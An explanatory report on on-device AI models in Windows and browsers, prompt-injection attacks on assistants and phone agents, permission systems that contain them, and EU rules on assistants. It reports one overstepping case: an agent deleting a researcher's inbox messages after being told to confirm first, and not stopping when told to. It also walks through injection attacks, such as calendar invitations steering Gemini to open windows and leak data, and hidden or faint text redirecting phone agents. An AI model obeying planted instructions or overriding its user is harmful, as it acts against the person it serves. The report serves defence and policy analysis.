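The hardest thing to check is whether a user's choices last through an update. Microsoft updates AI components separately from the rest of Windows, and Notebookcheck found no page saying whether a removed component might return with a later update. Large updates also add new features. Support for version 24H2 of Home and Pro ended on 13 October 2026, so users who had removed or switched off its AI features had to move to a newer version and go through the settings again.

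### Models that come with Windows

Some of the parts that users cannot remove are AI models. A language model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters, plus software to run it. If Windows supplies one, an app does not have to include its own. The app sends text to Windows, which runs the model on the computer's own chips and returns the answer.

Microsoft's *Windows Copilot+ AI components* describes four AI components, three for images and Phi Silica for text. Notebookcheck reports that Microsoft's technical list of updates has nine. The other five include Content Extraction, Image Search and Semantic Analysis, which Notebookcheck says sound the most like software that reads the user's own material. The names do not show what these components read or whether they keep anything, and Microsoft should explain that on its consumer page.

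Phi Silica can summarise and rewrite text. In June 2026 Microsoft announced a much more capable model, Aion 1.0 Plan, which has 14 billion parameters and "ships in-box as part of Windows on capable devices". Apps will be able to use it to work out what a user wants, call tools, manage files and direct other agents. Microsoft promised it for "the coming months", and it is unclear whether any PC has it yet.

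Microsoft says "applications" can call Aion 1.0 Plan, without specifying which ones. Any developer can use Phi Silica through standard Windows functions, and Aion 1.0 Plan will probably work the same way.

Windows does not ask users about the model itself, because the model comes with the operating system. Users can see afterwards which apps have used the current models on the "Text and image generation" page.

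Users probably can't remove the built-in 14-billion-parameter model if Microsoft treats it like Phi Silica. At four bits per parameter, a common level of compression, the model would take up about 7 gigabytes, or nearly 3% of the smallest disk allowed in a Copilot+ PC.

Microsoft is already replacing one model without asking users. *Microsoft Aion Instruct* (Al-Joundi, 2026) announced that a smaller relative of Plan would take over from Phi Silica, starting with testers in late November and reaching everyone else from late January 2027. For most apps, the change "will happen behind the scenes". The new model has 2.3 billion parameters instead of 3.8 billion, so it should take up less space. It can also take in 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once instead of 3,500, which is roughly 24,000 English words instead of 2,600.

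It would be reasonable to notify users when a model gains an ability that affects privacy, such as managing files when it could previously only rewrite text. Asking them to approve every new version would be pointless, since few could judge the difference.

Aion Instruct also puts an invisible watermark in the text it writes. Microsoft added the watermark to comply with rules in some regions on marking AI output. Someone who uses Aion Instruct to polish a letter may therefore send watermarked text without knowing it.

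People who chose a PC without an AI chip may get these models too, because Microsoft is extending Aion Instruct to common graphics cards, including NVIDIA's RTX series.

### Models that browsers download

Microsoft's browser, Edge, has its own built-in model. In 2025, Microsoft gave web developers access to one called Phi-4-mini (Microsoft, 2026). *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 19 November 2026 the company replaced Phi-4-mini with Aion Instruct and began a trial that lets websites run the new model on a visitor's computer.

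Edge gives users a better choice than Windows does. In *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Microsoft Edge*, Brink (2026) shows a switch named "On-device AI", under "Copilot and AI" in the settings of version 158 and later. According to the tutorial, the switch controls whether Edge saves models on the device at all, works on every edition of Windows and is off by default. Features that depend on a model may stop working without it, which is an acceptable drawback. Brink links to similar instructions for Chrome.

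Faisal's statement that websites can use the model "with no data sent to a server" is true only of the model itself. The website's code supplies the text and receives the answer, and it can send both to the website's owner. A visitor who pastes a medical letter into a page that offers to explain it locally still has to trust the owner not to collect it.

### What a local model protects

A local model keeps text off the servers of the company that would otherwise have run the model, so there is no copy there for staff to review, hackers to steal or a court to demand. The model also works without an internet connection.

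Running a model locally does not protect users from the app that uses it. A mail program could summarise a user's messages with Phi Silica, store the summaries and upload them. With Aion 1.0 Plan, a local model could also move or delete the user's files by mistake.

Conventional Windows programs already have unrestricted access to the user's files, and a free, capable built-in model could make this problem worse. Until now, a dishonest program searching for medical letters among thousands of documents had to upload everything or include its own model. With a model supplied by Windows, it could sort the documents on the user's computer and send out only the interesting ones, which would be harder to notice. This is a risk to plan for rather than a reported attack. The "Text and image generation" page might reveal such a program, but permission prompts for file access would protect users far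 more.

### Microsoft's case and its cuts

Microsoft argues that building the models into Windows makes AI features faster, less dependent on the cloud and more private. It also lists accessibility among the uses of Phi Silica. If every user could delete a shared model, apps and accessibility aids that rely on it would stop working, perhaps for other users of the same PC. Separate updates let Microsoft improve a model without waiting for the next version of Windows.

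These are good reasons to supply the models, but weaker ones for making them impossible to remove. Developers already have to handle the many PCs without these models, so an app that fails without one is badly made. Microsoft has also shown that removal is possible. On 28 July 2026 it turned the Image Creation model into a separate package and let users of versions 24H2 and 25H2 delete it. The same update brought new versions of four other AI components, none of which users can remove.

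Microsoft had promised a Windows 11 with less AI, according to Miranda's headline. TechRadar's *Windows 11 cuts back some AI features* reported that in October the company began removing Copilot commands for OneDrive files, such as "Summarize" and "Create FAQ", from the right-click menu. This partly addresses users' complaints about AI buttons appearing everywhere.

Two weeks earlier, however, chief executive Satya Nadella had presented Windows as a platform for AI agents that do much of their work on the PC itself (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft shows off new Windows software, revamped for agentic AI*). Microsoft is tidying menus by removing buttons, but it is also adding models and connectors underneath, so users who wanted less AI software on their computers are mostly getting more.

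### Removal scripts

Some users turn to unofficial tools. The best known is probably RemoveWindowsAI, a free script by a developer called zoicware. *Automatically Remove AI Features From Windows 11* (Posch, 2025) describes how the script tries to disable or remove all the AI features automatically. In October 2026, ソフトアンテナ reported that the script had broken the Windows interface for some users, especially when older versions of Windows 11 installed updates.

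Such a script changes parts of the system that Microsoft expects to be in place, so the next update may well cause problems. It also needs extensive access to the computer, and most people who run it cannot read its code. Anyone considering one should first use the official switches, which cover Recall, Copilot and Click to Do, and make a full backup before trying to remove the rest.

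## Hidden instructions: attacks on assistants and permission systems that limit them

An assistant that has exactly the permissions its user meant to give it can still act against her if it follows instructions in text that someone else wrote. In this attack, called prompt injection, the attacker doesn't need to break into the system, because assistants read other people's text as part of their normal work.

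### Calendar invitations that steered Gemini

The best-known attack on a mainstream assistant used calendar invitations. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested three assistants built on Google's Gemini: the web app, the mobile app and Google Assistant. They sent an invitation whose title contained instructions for Gemini. When the user asked about upcoming events, Gemini read the title with the rest of the calendar and followed the instructions. The attack also worked when the instructions were sent by email.

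In demonstrations on the researchers' own accounts, Gemini deleted a calendar event, turned on a boiler, opened a window and joined a video call that let the attacker see the user. It also sent meeting titles and an email's subject line to an outside website. Users can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders, but it would still add those from a colleague or an abusive partner.

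Google had tried to prevent one part of Gemini from misusing another. A coordinating model handles the conversation with the user and assigns work to smaller agents for the calendar, home devices and so on. Only the coordinator can start another agent, and the agents don't share their working material. But the coordinator has to read the calendar agent's output to pass it on, and that output included the attacker's instructions. Some of these were to act only after an ordinary reply from the user, so the action seemed to follow from what the user had said.

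The paper presents 14 attack scenarios, but for three of them (phishing, disinformation and a self-spreading email) it relies on the other demonstrations or on earlier work. The attacks were clearly possible, but the paper gives no number of attempts or success rates, so readers can't tell how often they would have worked. Nassi and colleagues rated ten of the 14 as high risk or worse. Their likelihood score measures how little skill, equipment and preparation an attacker needs, not how often an attack succeeds.

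The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google responded with more confirmations before sensitive actions, stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. It said it had rerun the original attacks, and many variations, against the new defences. Google also called the scenarios "theoretical" in its statement, although the researchers had filmed the attacks on a product in public use.

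Nassi and colleagues estimated that a package of defences would reduce every risk to medium or lower, but they rescored the risks without repeating the attacks. One of their proposals is to work out what the assistant would do with and without the outside text and, if the two differ, to ask the user for confirmation. That should catch a calendar entry that makes the assistant open a window. Like Aura's confirmations, it would also interrupt many legitimate tasks.

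### Phone agents and text the user does not see

The text an agent receives through an accessibility service can include words that the app does not display. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when some of that text is hostile. They ran 420 trials on physical phones with MobileRun and Mobile-Use, two programs that operate Android phones mainly through accessibility data, and tested each program with two models that anyone can download.

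The researchers planted instructions in nine places, including notifications, a web page, a calendar entry, a shopping list and the notes attached to a contact. Most of the instructions told the agent to leave its task, open the phone's settings and report the build number, a harmless stand-in for private data.

| Program and model | Attack completed | At least one unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
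| MobileRun with Gemma 4 | 82.2% | 88.9% |
| MobileRun with Qwen 3.6 | 54.4% | 56.1% |
| Mobile-Use with Gemma 4 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Mobile-Use with Qwen 3.6 | 15.0% | 27.5% |

These are averages over several kinds of attack, with only five trials for each combination, so small differences mean little. The difference between the best and worst rows is too large to be due to chance. Even in the best row, the agent began to do something its user had not asked for in more than a quarter of the trials.

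Attacks using text that only the agent could see, in an app that looked normal to a person, succeeded in 38 of 50 trials across all the set-ups. Screenshots could help an agent notice that this text isn't on the screen. Adding them to MobileRun's input lowered the attacks' overall success rate in three of four comparisons and raised it slightly in the fourth, but many attacks still worked. Deivasigamani and colleagues recommend that agents keep track of which app each piece of text came from and check any switch to another app against the user's request, but they had not tested these defences.

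Screenshots can carry hidden text too. In *(A)I Sees What You Don't*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked five open-source agents that control a phone from a connected PC. They designed seven attacks, ran each 20 times per agent, and found every agent vulnerable to at least six. All the attacks require a malicious app on the phone. Some display text too faint for a person to notice, and others interfere with the pictures or typed text passing between the phone and PC.

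Six models read the faint text in at least 18 of 20 attempts, but this test counted an attack as successful if the model could read the words, whether or not it obeyed them. In one combined demonstration, an agent obeyed the text and ran the attacker's command on the PC. The researchers notified the affected developers and proposed keeping screenshots in memory and securing the connection.

Several of these attacks have no direct equivalent against assistants built into a phone, because those assistants do not need a PC. The faint text might still affect Gemini and Doubao, which also work from screenshots.

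Attackers may not need to hide their instructions. *MIRAGE* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) placed instructions in ordinary-looking reviews, comments and messages in 1,111 screenshots from ten popular apps. Five models took the attacker's preferred action in 23.0% to 30.2% of cases. The average rate was highest for Amazon screenshots, at 43%, and lowest for TikTok's, at 20%. How realistic the text looked did not affect its success, so a filter that searches for odd-looking text would be a weak defence. Each test asked for a single action on a still image, and the researchers wrote the tasks so that the planted text was a plausible thing to tap. Some of the actions counted as successful attacks may therefore have been ordinary mistakes.

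None of these percentages can be applied to an assistant on sale today. Only Nassi and colleagues attacked a finished product, and Google has since changed it. The other experiments used open-source agents, mostly with models smaller or older than the best available now. Doubao, by contrast, followed none of the hidden instructions in the tests by Zou and colleagues. The results suggest that better models follow hidden instructions less often, but no experiment has shown that a model never will.

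### Why the right permissions did not help

Gemini was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The user whose window opened wanted it to read her calendar and to control her windows, so a permission check would have passed. The same is true of the phone agents that went to the settings and read out the build number. (Some of the attacks on PC-controlled agents are different, because they exploit unprotected connections, which developers can repair like any other flaw.)

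Withdrawing the permission would have prevented the attack, but the user would also have lost the feature. The harm came from the assistant combining two permissions at the wrong moment, following a stranger's instructions. An assistant with permission to read mail but not to send anything can't forward a private message, whatever instructions an attacker gives it.

Telling an assistant to be careful is no substitute for a permission system. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an open-source agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Her instruction was just part of the model's input, and no other software enforced it.

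### Permissions that expire with the task

AgentSentry, a design by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Grants the Agent Power?*, gives permissions to the task instead of the assistant. Suppose a user asks for a summary of today's email, and one message contains the line "forward this", followed by a stranger's address. AgentSentry would handle the request like this:

1. **Interpreting the request.** Before the agent opens any mail, a separate component turns the user's words into a structured task, in this case summarising today's messages.
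2. **Writing the rules.** Another component selects a security template for that kind of task and fills it in. Each rule has the form (*agent, resource, operation, context*) → allow or deny. Here the rule is (*assistant, today's email, read, this task*) → allow.
3. **Reading the mail.** The agent reads every message, including the planted line. Assume the worst, that the model believes the line and tries to forward the message.
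4. **Checking the action.** AgentSentry intercepts the attempt and looks for a rule that allows sending. It finds none and refuses, because it denies anything that no rule allows.
5. **Finishing.** The agent completes the summary, and the permission to read the mail expires.

No message leaves the account, even though the attacker has completely fooled the model. The great advantage of this approach is that nobody has to recognise the attack. It works only if the component that interprets the request never treats the email as part of that request.

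The protection weakens when the task includes sending a message. If the user had asked for a summary and a reply to Ana, the rules would have to allow a message but restrict it to Ana. The rules also do not protect the summary, because the planted line could make it misleading or add a link to a fraudulent site. In one of the calendar attacks, Gemini needed no permission to recommend that the user invest in a project the attacker had chosen.

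Cai and colleagues tested AgentSentry on a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to sign up for an app and fetch the verification code from her email. The email also told the agent to send private messages to an attacker. The agent sent them when it ran without AgentSentry, but with AgentSentry it completed the registration and sent nothing. This was a single demonstration on a simulated phone, and they did not report a success rate over many attacks, how much delay AgentSentry adds, or how often it wrongly blocks tasks.

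### Rules for part of a page or an app

Permission to use a calendar usually covers every entry. AC4A, by Sharma and Grossman (2026), lets a user grant much narrower permission, such as reading only the entries for June 2026. Each permission combines a resource with an action, and the resources form a hierarchy, so access to a year includes its months and days.

When the agent attempts something, the app reports which resources the attempt needs. AC4A then subtracts what the user has granted for that action. If *N* is the set of resources needed and *G*₁ to *G*ₖ are the sets granted, the remainder is

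*R* = *N* \ (*G*₁ ∪ … ∪ *G*ₖ),

and AC4A allows the attempt only if *R* is empty. With permission to read June, a request to read July leaves July in the remainder, so AC4A refuses it. It also refuses to add an event on 29 June, because it checks reading and creating separately. In the email example, permission to read today's messages would not let the agent forward one.

On web pages, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources, and AC4A hides the parts the agent has no permission for before the agent sees them. In a flight-booking test, the agent could see flights on Expedia but could not book one until the user allowed that particular booking. It then needed another permission to read the user's credit card. Hiding parts of the page also gives an attacker fewer places to put instructions, because the agent can't follow instructions in a comment it doesn't see.

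App developers have to write these descriptions and keep them up to date. Outsiders can write them for web pages, as Sharma and Grossman did for Outlook's calendar without Microsoft's help. A redesign can break a description, and anything it omits stays visible to the agent. The user then grants the permissions herself or lets a language model draft them for her approval. In a mode called YOLO, the system also grants any permission the model flags as missing. It might therefore grant the permission that a planted instruction such as "forward this" needs, and Sharma and Grossman say the mode is not secure.

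AC4A's permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one appointment on a certain day could later delete another on the same day. AC4A also can't yet express a limit such as "purchases under $200". Sharma and Grossman present two case studies but don't measure what share of attacks AC4A stops or how much delay it adds. They describe access control as necessary but not sufficient, and don't claim that it solves prompt injection.

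### A separate set of rules for each app

*Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes CSAgent, the system with the best measured results. CSAgent gives each app a "context space", a file of rules that developers write in advance with a language model's help. An operating system service enforces the rules before every action.

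The rules depend on why the user wants something done. If she has asked to delete a particular file, the agent may delete the file she named unless the system needs it. If she has asked to clean up temporary files, the agent may delete only old files in temporary folders. For an action *f* and a purpose *i*, the service allows *f* only if every condition in the rule set *P*_f(*i*) is true. A language model picks the purpose from the user's request, so a malicious email shouldn't be able to change the model's choice. In the summary example, the rules for sending mail might list writing a new message, sending a draft and replying automatically as purposes. Summarising is not on the list, so the service would block the forwarding or ask the user.

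Gong and colleagues tested CSAgent on three sets of tasks and report that it stopped 99.36% of attacks. That figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to the best result; an ordinary average is about 98.9%. More importantly, two of the three sets contained no hidden instructions. They paired a user's request with an unrelated action to test whether CSAgent detected the mismatch.

The third test, AgentDojo, does plant instructions in the material an agent reads. Attacks succeeded 47.18% of the time without protection and 1.97% with CSAgent, and all the attacks that still succeeded were in travel tasks. However, CSAgent hindered the agents' proper work much more in this test. Agents under attack completed 53.75% of their proper tasks without CSAgent and 35.48% with it, and the work took 48% longer. Many AgentDojo tasks depend on email or web pages, which CSAgent treated as untrusted.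 The researchers ended a task as soon as a check failed, so agents would have completed more tasks if a user could have approved the blocked actions.

| System | Who writes the rules | What enforces them | Attacks stopped | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSentry | Software, from templates, for each task | A layer between the agent and the phone's apps | The one demonstrated | Not measured |
| AC4A | Developers or outsiders describe the app, and the user grants permissions | A layer between the agent and the app or page | Not measured | Not measured |
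| CSAgent | App developers, with a model's help | A service in the operating system | 98% to 99.9%, depending on the test | On average 9.33% fewer tasks completed and 6.83% more time |

Gong and colleagues also offer a proof that no unsafe action can get through if the rules cover every unsafe case. Writing rules that complete is the hard part. The Android apps in their tests needed about 150 rule sets each, and the first versions of those rules missed some attacks.

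Like Microsoft's containers and Aura, all three systems put the decision outside the model that reads the hostile text. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposals of this general kind with five commercial agents and found large gaps between the two groups in usability, transparency and user control.

### How people answer an agent's requests

CSAgent prompts the user when its rules don't settle a case, AC4A can do the same, and Google's fixes for Gemini rely partly on user confirmations. Their protection therefore depends on how carefully users answer these prompts.

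Yan notes that, long before agents, researchers had found that people often overlook or misunderstand permissions. Agents request permission far more often than a newly installed app does, and newer studies suggest that experience with software doesn't solve the problem.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully. One interviewee said there was no way to go through them all. The paper also cites a report that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its requests. Most requests from a coding agent are probably reasonable, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness, but it does mean that a rare bad request arrives among many good ones.

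*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, it might show a short command to run a script but not what the script would do to the user's files. Reports of problems can't show how often such failures happen, but they suggest that better wording would help only some of these users.

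Yan's experiment is the closest to ordinary use of a built-in assistant. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what participants had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Members of the third group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

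| | Asked about every action | Model decided some | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions approved when asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Requests to read private messages approved | 12 of 34 | 19 of 44 | 17 of 23 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who had just written rules approved the most requests, although one might expect them to be the most careful. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. Only 15 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group did so automatically. Setting rules may have made people feel that someone had already checked the request, but the experiment did not test this.

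Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which a person might welcome without having asked for it. Nothing real was at stake in the simulation, and Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the others. After statistical correction, the difference between this group and the one helped by a model was also too uncertain to rely on. Still, 17 of the 23 rule-writers who received a request to read someone's private messages approved it, and that is hard to explain as a welcome extra.

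All three groups reported a high sense of control, so asking users whether they feel in control may be a poor way for companies to judge their permission screens.

Simple rules such as "never delete" also need software that can identify which actions delete something. In a separate test of Yan's classifier, a "never" rule failed to block 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others.

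Assistants would still need to ask for permission if everyone had the same defaults. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) studied how 203 US participants decide what data an agent may use. According to the summary in *PrivacySIM* (2026), they differed so widely that hardly any request had an answer that suited everybody, and the same person would share her location for one purpose and refuse it for another.

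### Letting the act grant the access

User-driven access control, a proposal from 2012, avoids many of these questions. The system treats an action the user would take anyway as permission, as the "open" dialog does with files. Similarly, if the operating system drew an app's camera button, pressing it could take one photo and give the app access to only that photo. The user doesn't have to imagine what the program might do later, because she grants access at the moment she wants the result.

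An assistant could use this method for the steps that matter most. Once it has drafted a message to Ana, the phone itself could draw a button labelled "Send to Ana" that also shows the text of the message. Tapping the button would authorise that message to that person. If a planted instruction had changed the recipient, the button would show a stranger's number, and the user would at least be looking at it when she decided whether to send.

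The operating system would have to draw the button where the agent can't alter it, and it would have to ignore any tap the agent simulates. On the Doubao phone, that would require an exception to the assistant's permission to tap in any app. The second phone's fingerprint check for payments already works on a similar principle.

The method works poorly for searching, because a user who has to find Ana's message herself before sharing it has already done much of the assistant's work. A temporary permission to read, limited to the task, is more practical for this step. If the assistant obeys a planted instruction while it searches, it still has no permission to send anything until the user presses the button.

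## What control to require: company principles, European law and the cases compared

Microsoft, Google and Signal have each published a list of what people should be able to expect from an AI assistant with access to their devices. All three want the assistant to get consent first. Microsoft's stated rule is the strictest, requiring the user to approve every action and every request for data, according to the summary in Petri's *Windows 11 Takes Its First Step Toward True Agentic Computing*. Google promises that Gemini will automate an app only when told to, and Tiwari and Whittaker of Signal ask for a choice for each app. All three also want users to be able to see what an assistant did and change their minds later.

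Whittaker, Microsoft and Google differ on defaults. Whittaker wants agents blocked from every app until the app's developer allows access. Microsoft turned its Windows agents off by default during the preview. Google lists "explicit user control" among its principles, but it connected WhatsApp to Gemini automatically and left users to disconnect it.

Only Signal thinks an app should be able to refuse an AI assistant access. Microsoft and Google write mainly about the user, the agent and the operating system, and treat the app's developer as a supplier of functions. Signal is also the only one to ask for protection for researchers who look for flaws. Microsoft wants Windows to verify agents' logs, and Google hires outside experts to audit parts of its code, so each company decides what is checked and who checks it.

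Each list suits its publisher's interests. Signal sells no assistant, so it would lose nothing under strict rules, while Microsoft and Google would have to give up features they have already announced. This is a reason not to let companies set the minimum, though it doesn't justify dismissing any of the lists.

Microsoft's principles, as Petri summarises them, require sensitive data that an agent accesses to follow the same standards that apply to human users. This requirement is also weaker than it looks, because an agent with the same access as a person can pose greater risks. It can copy a whole folder of tax returns in seconds, much faster than a person could read them, and it might follow a note in one of them telling it to send the rest to a stranger, which a person would probably ignore.

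### Data protection by default

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes part of this compulsory. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into their systems from the start, taking account of the available technology, its cost and the risks to people. They must also set defaults so that a product processes only the personal data necessary for each specific purpose. This covers how much data they collect, how far they process it, how long they keep it and who can access it.

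Recall's first design would have done badly on all four counts. It would have recorded the whole screen by default, with no time limit, and stored the extracted text where any program running under the user's account could open it.

It is less certain that Article 25 would have stopped it. Necessity under the article depends on the purpose the company defines, and if that purpose is to help people find anything they have ever seen, recording almost everything is necessary. The article also binds only a "controller", meaning whoever decides why and how to process the data. Microsoft never receives the snapshots, so it could argue that it is not the controller. The user does make decisions about them, but the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. Ana's messages could therefore be kept in her friend's archive with no one answerable to her under the GDPR. A court might still hold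 that a company is a controller if it designs the recording and sets its defaults. The household exemption does not cover an employer whose staff use Recall for work.

Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Within days of Recall's announcement in May 2024, the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), said it was asking Microsoft what safeguards protected users' privacy. It added that companies should consider data protection from the outset and assess the risks before releasing a product. Microsoft made Recall opt-in a little over two weeks later, after researchers had also published their attacks.

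With Gemini, Google is clearly responsible because it receives the chats. It recently separated the setting for saving chats from the one for training on them, which suggests that it never needed to train on chats to provide a history. A regulator could reasonably ask why one setting controlled both for so long.

### Removing apps and changing defaults

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a competition law that also affects how much control users have. It applies to "gatekeepers", very large companies that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated Windows, Android, iOS and iPadOS under the act, but not macOS.

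Article 6(3) requires gatekeepers to let people uninstall apps easily. They can make an exception for an app that the system needs to function and that nobody else could supply separately. They must also let people change defaults that steer users towards the gatekeeper's own services. The uninstall rule is why users in the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, can uninstall Microsoft's Edge browser from Windows.

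The article is less useful for built-in assistants. Copilot is an app, and users everywhere can already remove it. The Settings agent is a function inside another app and Phi Silica is a component, so Microsoft could argue that the article covers neither. On Android, the app that hosts Gemini also provides Google's search, and a user may not want to lose both. The DMA provides for a screen where people choose their virtual assistant, but only for assistants that the Commission has designated. The Commission's first list of designated services, in September 2023, included no virtual assistants.

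Article 6(7) goes much further by requiring a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that its own services use.

### The decision on Android

In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what Article 6(7) means for AI assistants on Android. It adopted its final decision on 16 July and explained it in *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The decision is binding, but such proceedings cannot end in a fine and Google can still challenge it in court, according to the Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026).

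Google has to open 11 features to rival assistants. Users will be able to start another company's assistant with the home button or a spoken phrase. That assistant will be able to read the screen, search data that apps have stored on the phone, make suggestions without being asked and work in the background. It will also be able to operate other apps in both the ways Gemini can, through AppFunctions and screen automation. Most of this has to work by 1 August 2027, but Google has another year to let several assistants listen for their own phrases at once.

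From 2027, an assistant that the user downloads could therefore receive privileges that manufacturers have so far reserved for preinstalled software.

The Commission lets users decide which assistants may use which features. Reading app data, taking continuous input from the screen and automating apps count as separate features, so a user might be able to let an assistant read the screen without letting it operate apps. That would give users finer control than Google offers today for Gemini's screen automation. How fine that control is in practice will depend on the prompts Google designs.

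An assistant can use an app's AppFunctions and search its stored data only if both the developer and the user have agreed to share them. For screen automation, however, the Commission mentions only the user's consent. A messaging company could therefore refuse to declare any functions and still find a rival assistant tapping through its app, as happened to Chinese companies when the first Doubao phone went on sale.

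#### Who certifies the rivals

Google may require assistants to meet privacy, security and integrity standards for five of the features: screen automation, AppFunctions, control of system settings, access to stored app data, and suggestions based on context. Google and independent bodies will certify assistants that qualify. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and accept applications from 1 May, and each assessment may take at most four weeks.

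This certification was not in the Commission's draft of April 2026. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, regards it as a retreat. The five features are the ones a competitor needs most, and Google will write the detailed conditions for them. Some of these conditions are loose, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which is harder for a regulator to test than a technical specification. Google may also suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence that the assistant could cause users serious and immediate harm. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission insisted that a gatekeeper must not choose who benefits from Article 6(7). The analysis suggests that the Commission now sees AI agents as riskier than the connected devices in that case.

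That seems the right reason to treat them differently. A sentence on a web page could lead an AI assistant to forward someone's messages, which cannot happen with headphones. But letting a company help decide whether its competitors are safe is a poor arrangement, and the Commission has made it harder for outsiders to monitor. The draft required Google to hand over public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires it to do so automatically only for the final report on each feature.

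The list of restricted features also omits ambient data, which the Commission describes as a continuous stream from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. A rival assistant will need the user's consent for this stream, on the same terms as Google's own services, but Google cannot require certification. The Commission may have seen no need for it because ordinary Android apps can already ask to use the camera or record the screen. But continuous capture was what made Recall alarming, and an outside check would have been at least as useful for ambient data as for changing the screen's brightness, which is on the list.

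### Opening these powers or limiting them

The first argument for opening operating systems to rival AI services is competition. Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, argues that because most people carry only one phone, whoever controls its operating system controls which AI services can compete. It compares the current situation with Google's earlier dominance in search. Assistants, like search engines, improve with use, so an early lead could grow quickly and be hard to reverse.

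Giving rival assistants equal access to the phone could also improve privacy. Someone who dislikes Google keeping her chats for two months can already switch to another assistant, but it cannot do the same things on her phone. With equal access, a rival could compete by keeping no chats, and she could leave Gemini without losing those functions.

Apple (2026) argued against the April draft in a submission, saying that the Commission was relying on consent screens that few people could use sensibly, because they would have to understand lasting permissions held by several apps that affect one another. Apple said that an app with access to the screen, the microphone and other apps would have the access an attacker wants, and that a hidden instruction could make even a legitimate assistant act against its user. Encryption would not help, since it cannot protect data from software that can already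 read it. Apple's argument is nearly the same as Whittaker's, although Apple was about to release such an assistant itself.

Yan's experiment suggests that Apple is right about consent, but Apple's argument also applies to Siri AI. It too depends on a user agreeing once to something she can hardly picture, and a hostile message could mislead Siri as well as a rival assistant. Apple answers that the maker of an operating system has an incentive to look after its users, which app developers lack. But Microsoft had the same incentive in 2024, and it still planned to ship Recall switched on with its database unprotected.

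Google's narrower objection, in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, is that phone makers now help vet assistants, and the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without that check. Certification replaces much of this vetting, but not for ambient data.

Equal access need not mean unlimited access, though both sides argue as if it did. The Commission requires Google to give rivals solutions as effective as its own, without extra friction, so Google could not show warnings for competing assistants only. But nothing in the Commission's explanation prevents Google from confining every assistant, Gemini included, to the apps the user has picked. Equal treatment would then discourage needless restrictions, because Google would have to accept for Gemini any restriction it considered essential for rivals. Gemini should also have to pass certification. The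 certification conditions must not discriminate, but the Commission does not mention Gemini having to meet them.

### Features withheld from Europe

Apple rejected a similar arrangement for the iPhone. When it announced Siri AI in June 2026, it said the assistant would not come to iPhones or iPads in the EU with iOS 27, or to the Apple Watch there, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. According to Apple, regulators would have required it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps from the first day.

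Apple had offered an intermediary called Trusted System Agent. A rival assistant would have sent its requests to this agent instead of accessing apps directly, and Apple's software would have carried out those it judged safe. The idea resembles the Agent Kernel in the Aura design, and it has the advantage that software outside the assistant's own model would check its requests if the assistant were misled. But it would also let Apple decide what every competing assistant on the iPhone may do. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months.

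The Commission saw this as a request for an 18-month exemption. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*. He also said that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026).

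Both accounts are accurate but incomplete. The law allows Siri AI on a condition that Apple will not meet, and Apple chose to withhold the product. It is harder to establish how serious Apple's offer was. An unnamed Commission official told the Financial Times that Apple had supplied no concrete proposal beyond the general concept. Gruber (2026), a writer who follows Apple closely, finds Apple more believable because its people spoke on the record. Pixel Envy, however, cites a French report in which Apple said that none of its engineers were working on opening Siri AI to competitors, so even a detailed proposal may have existed only on paper.

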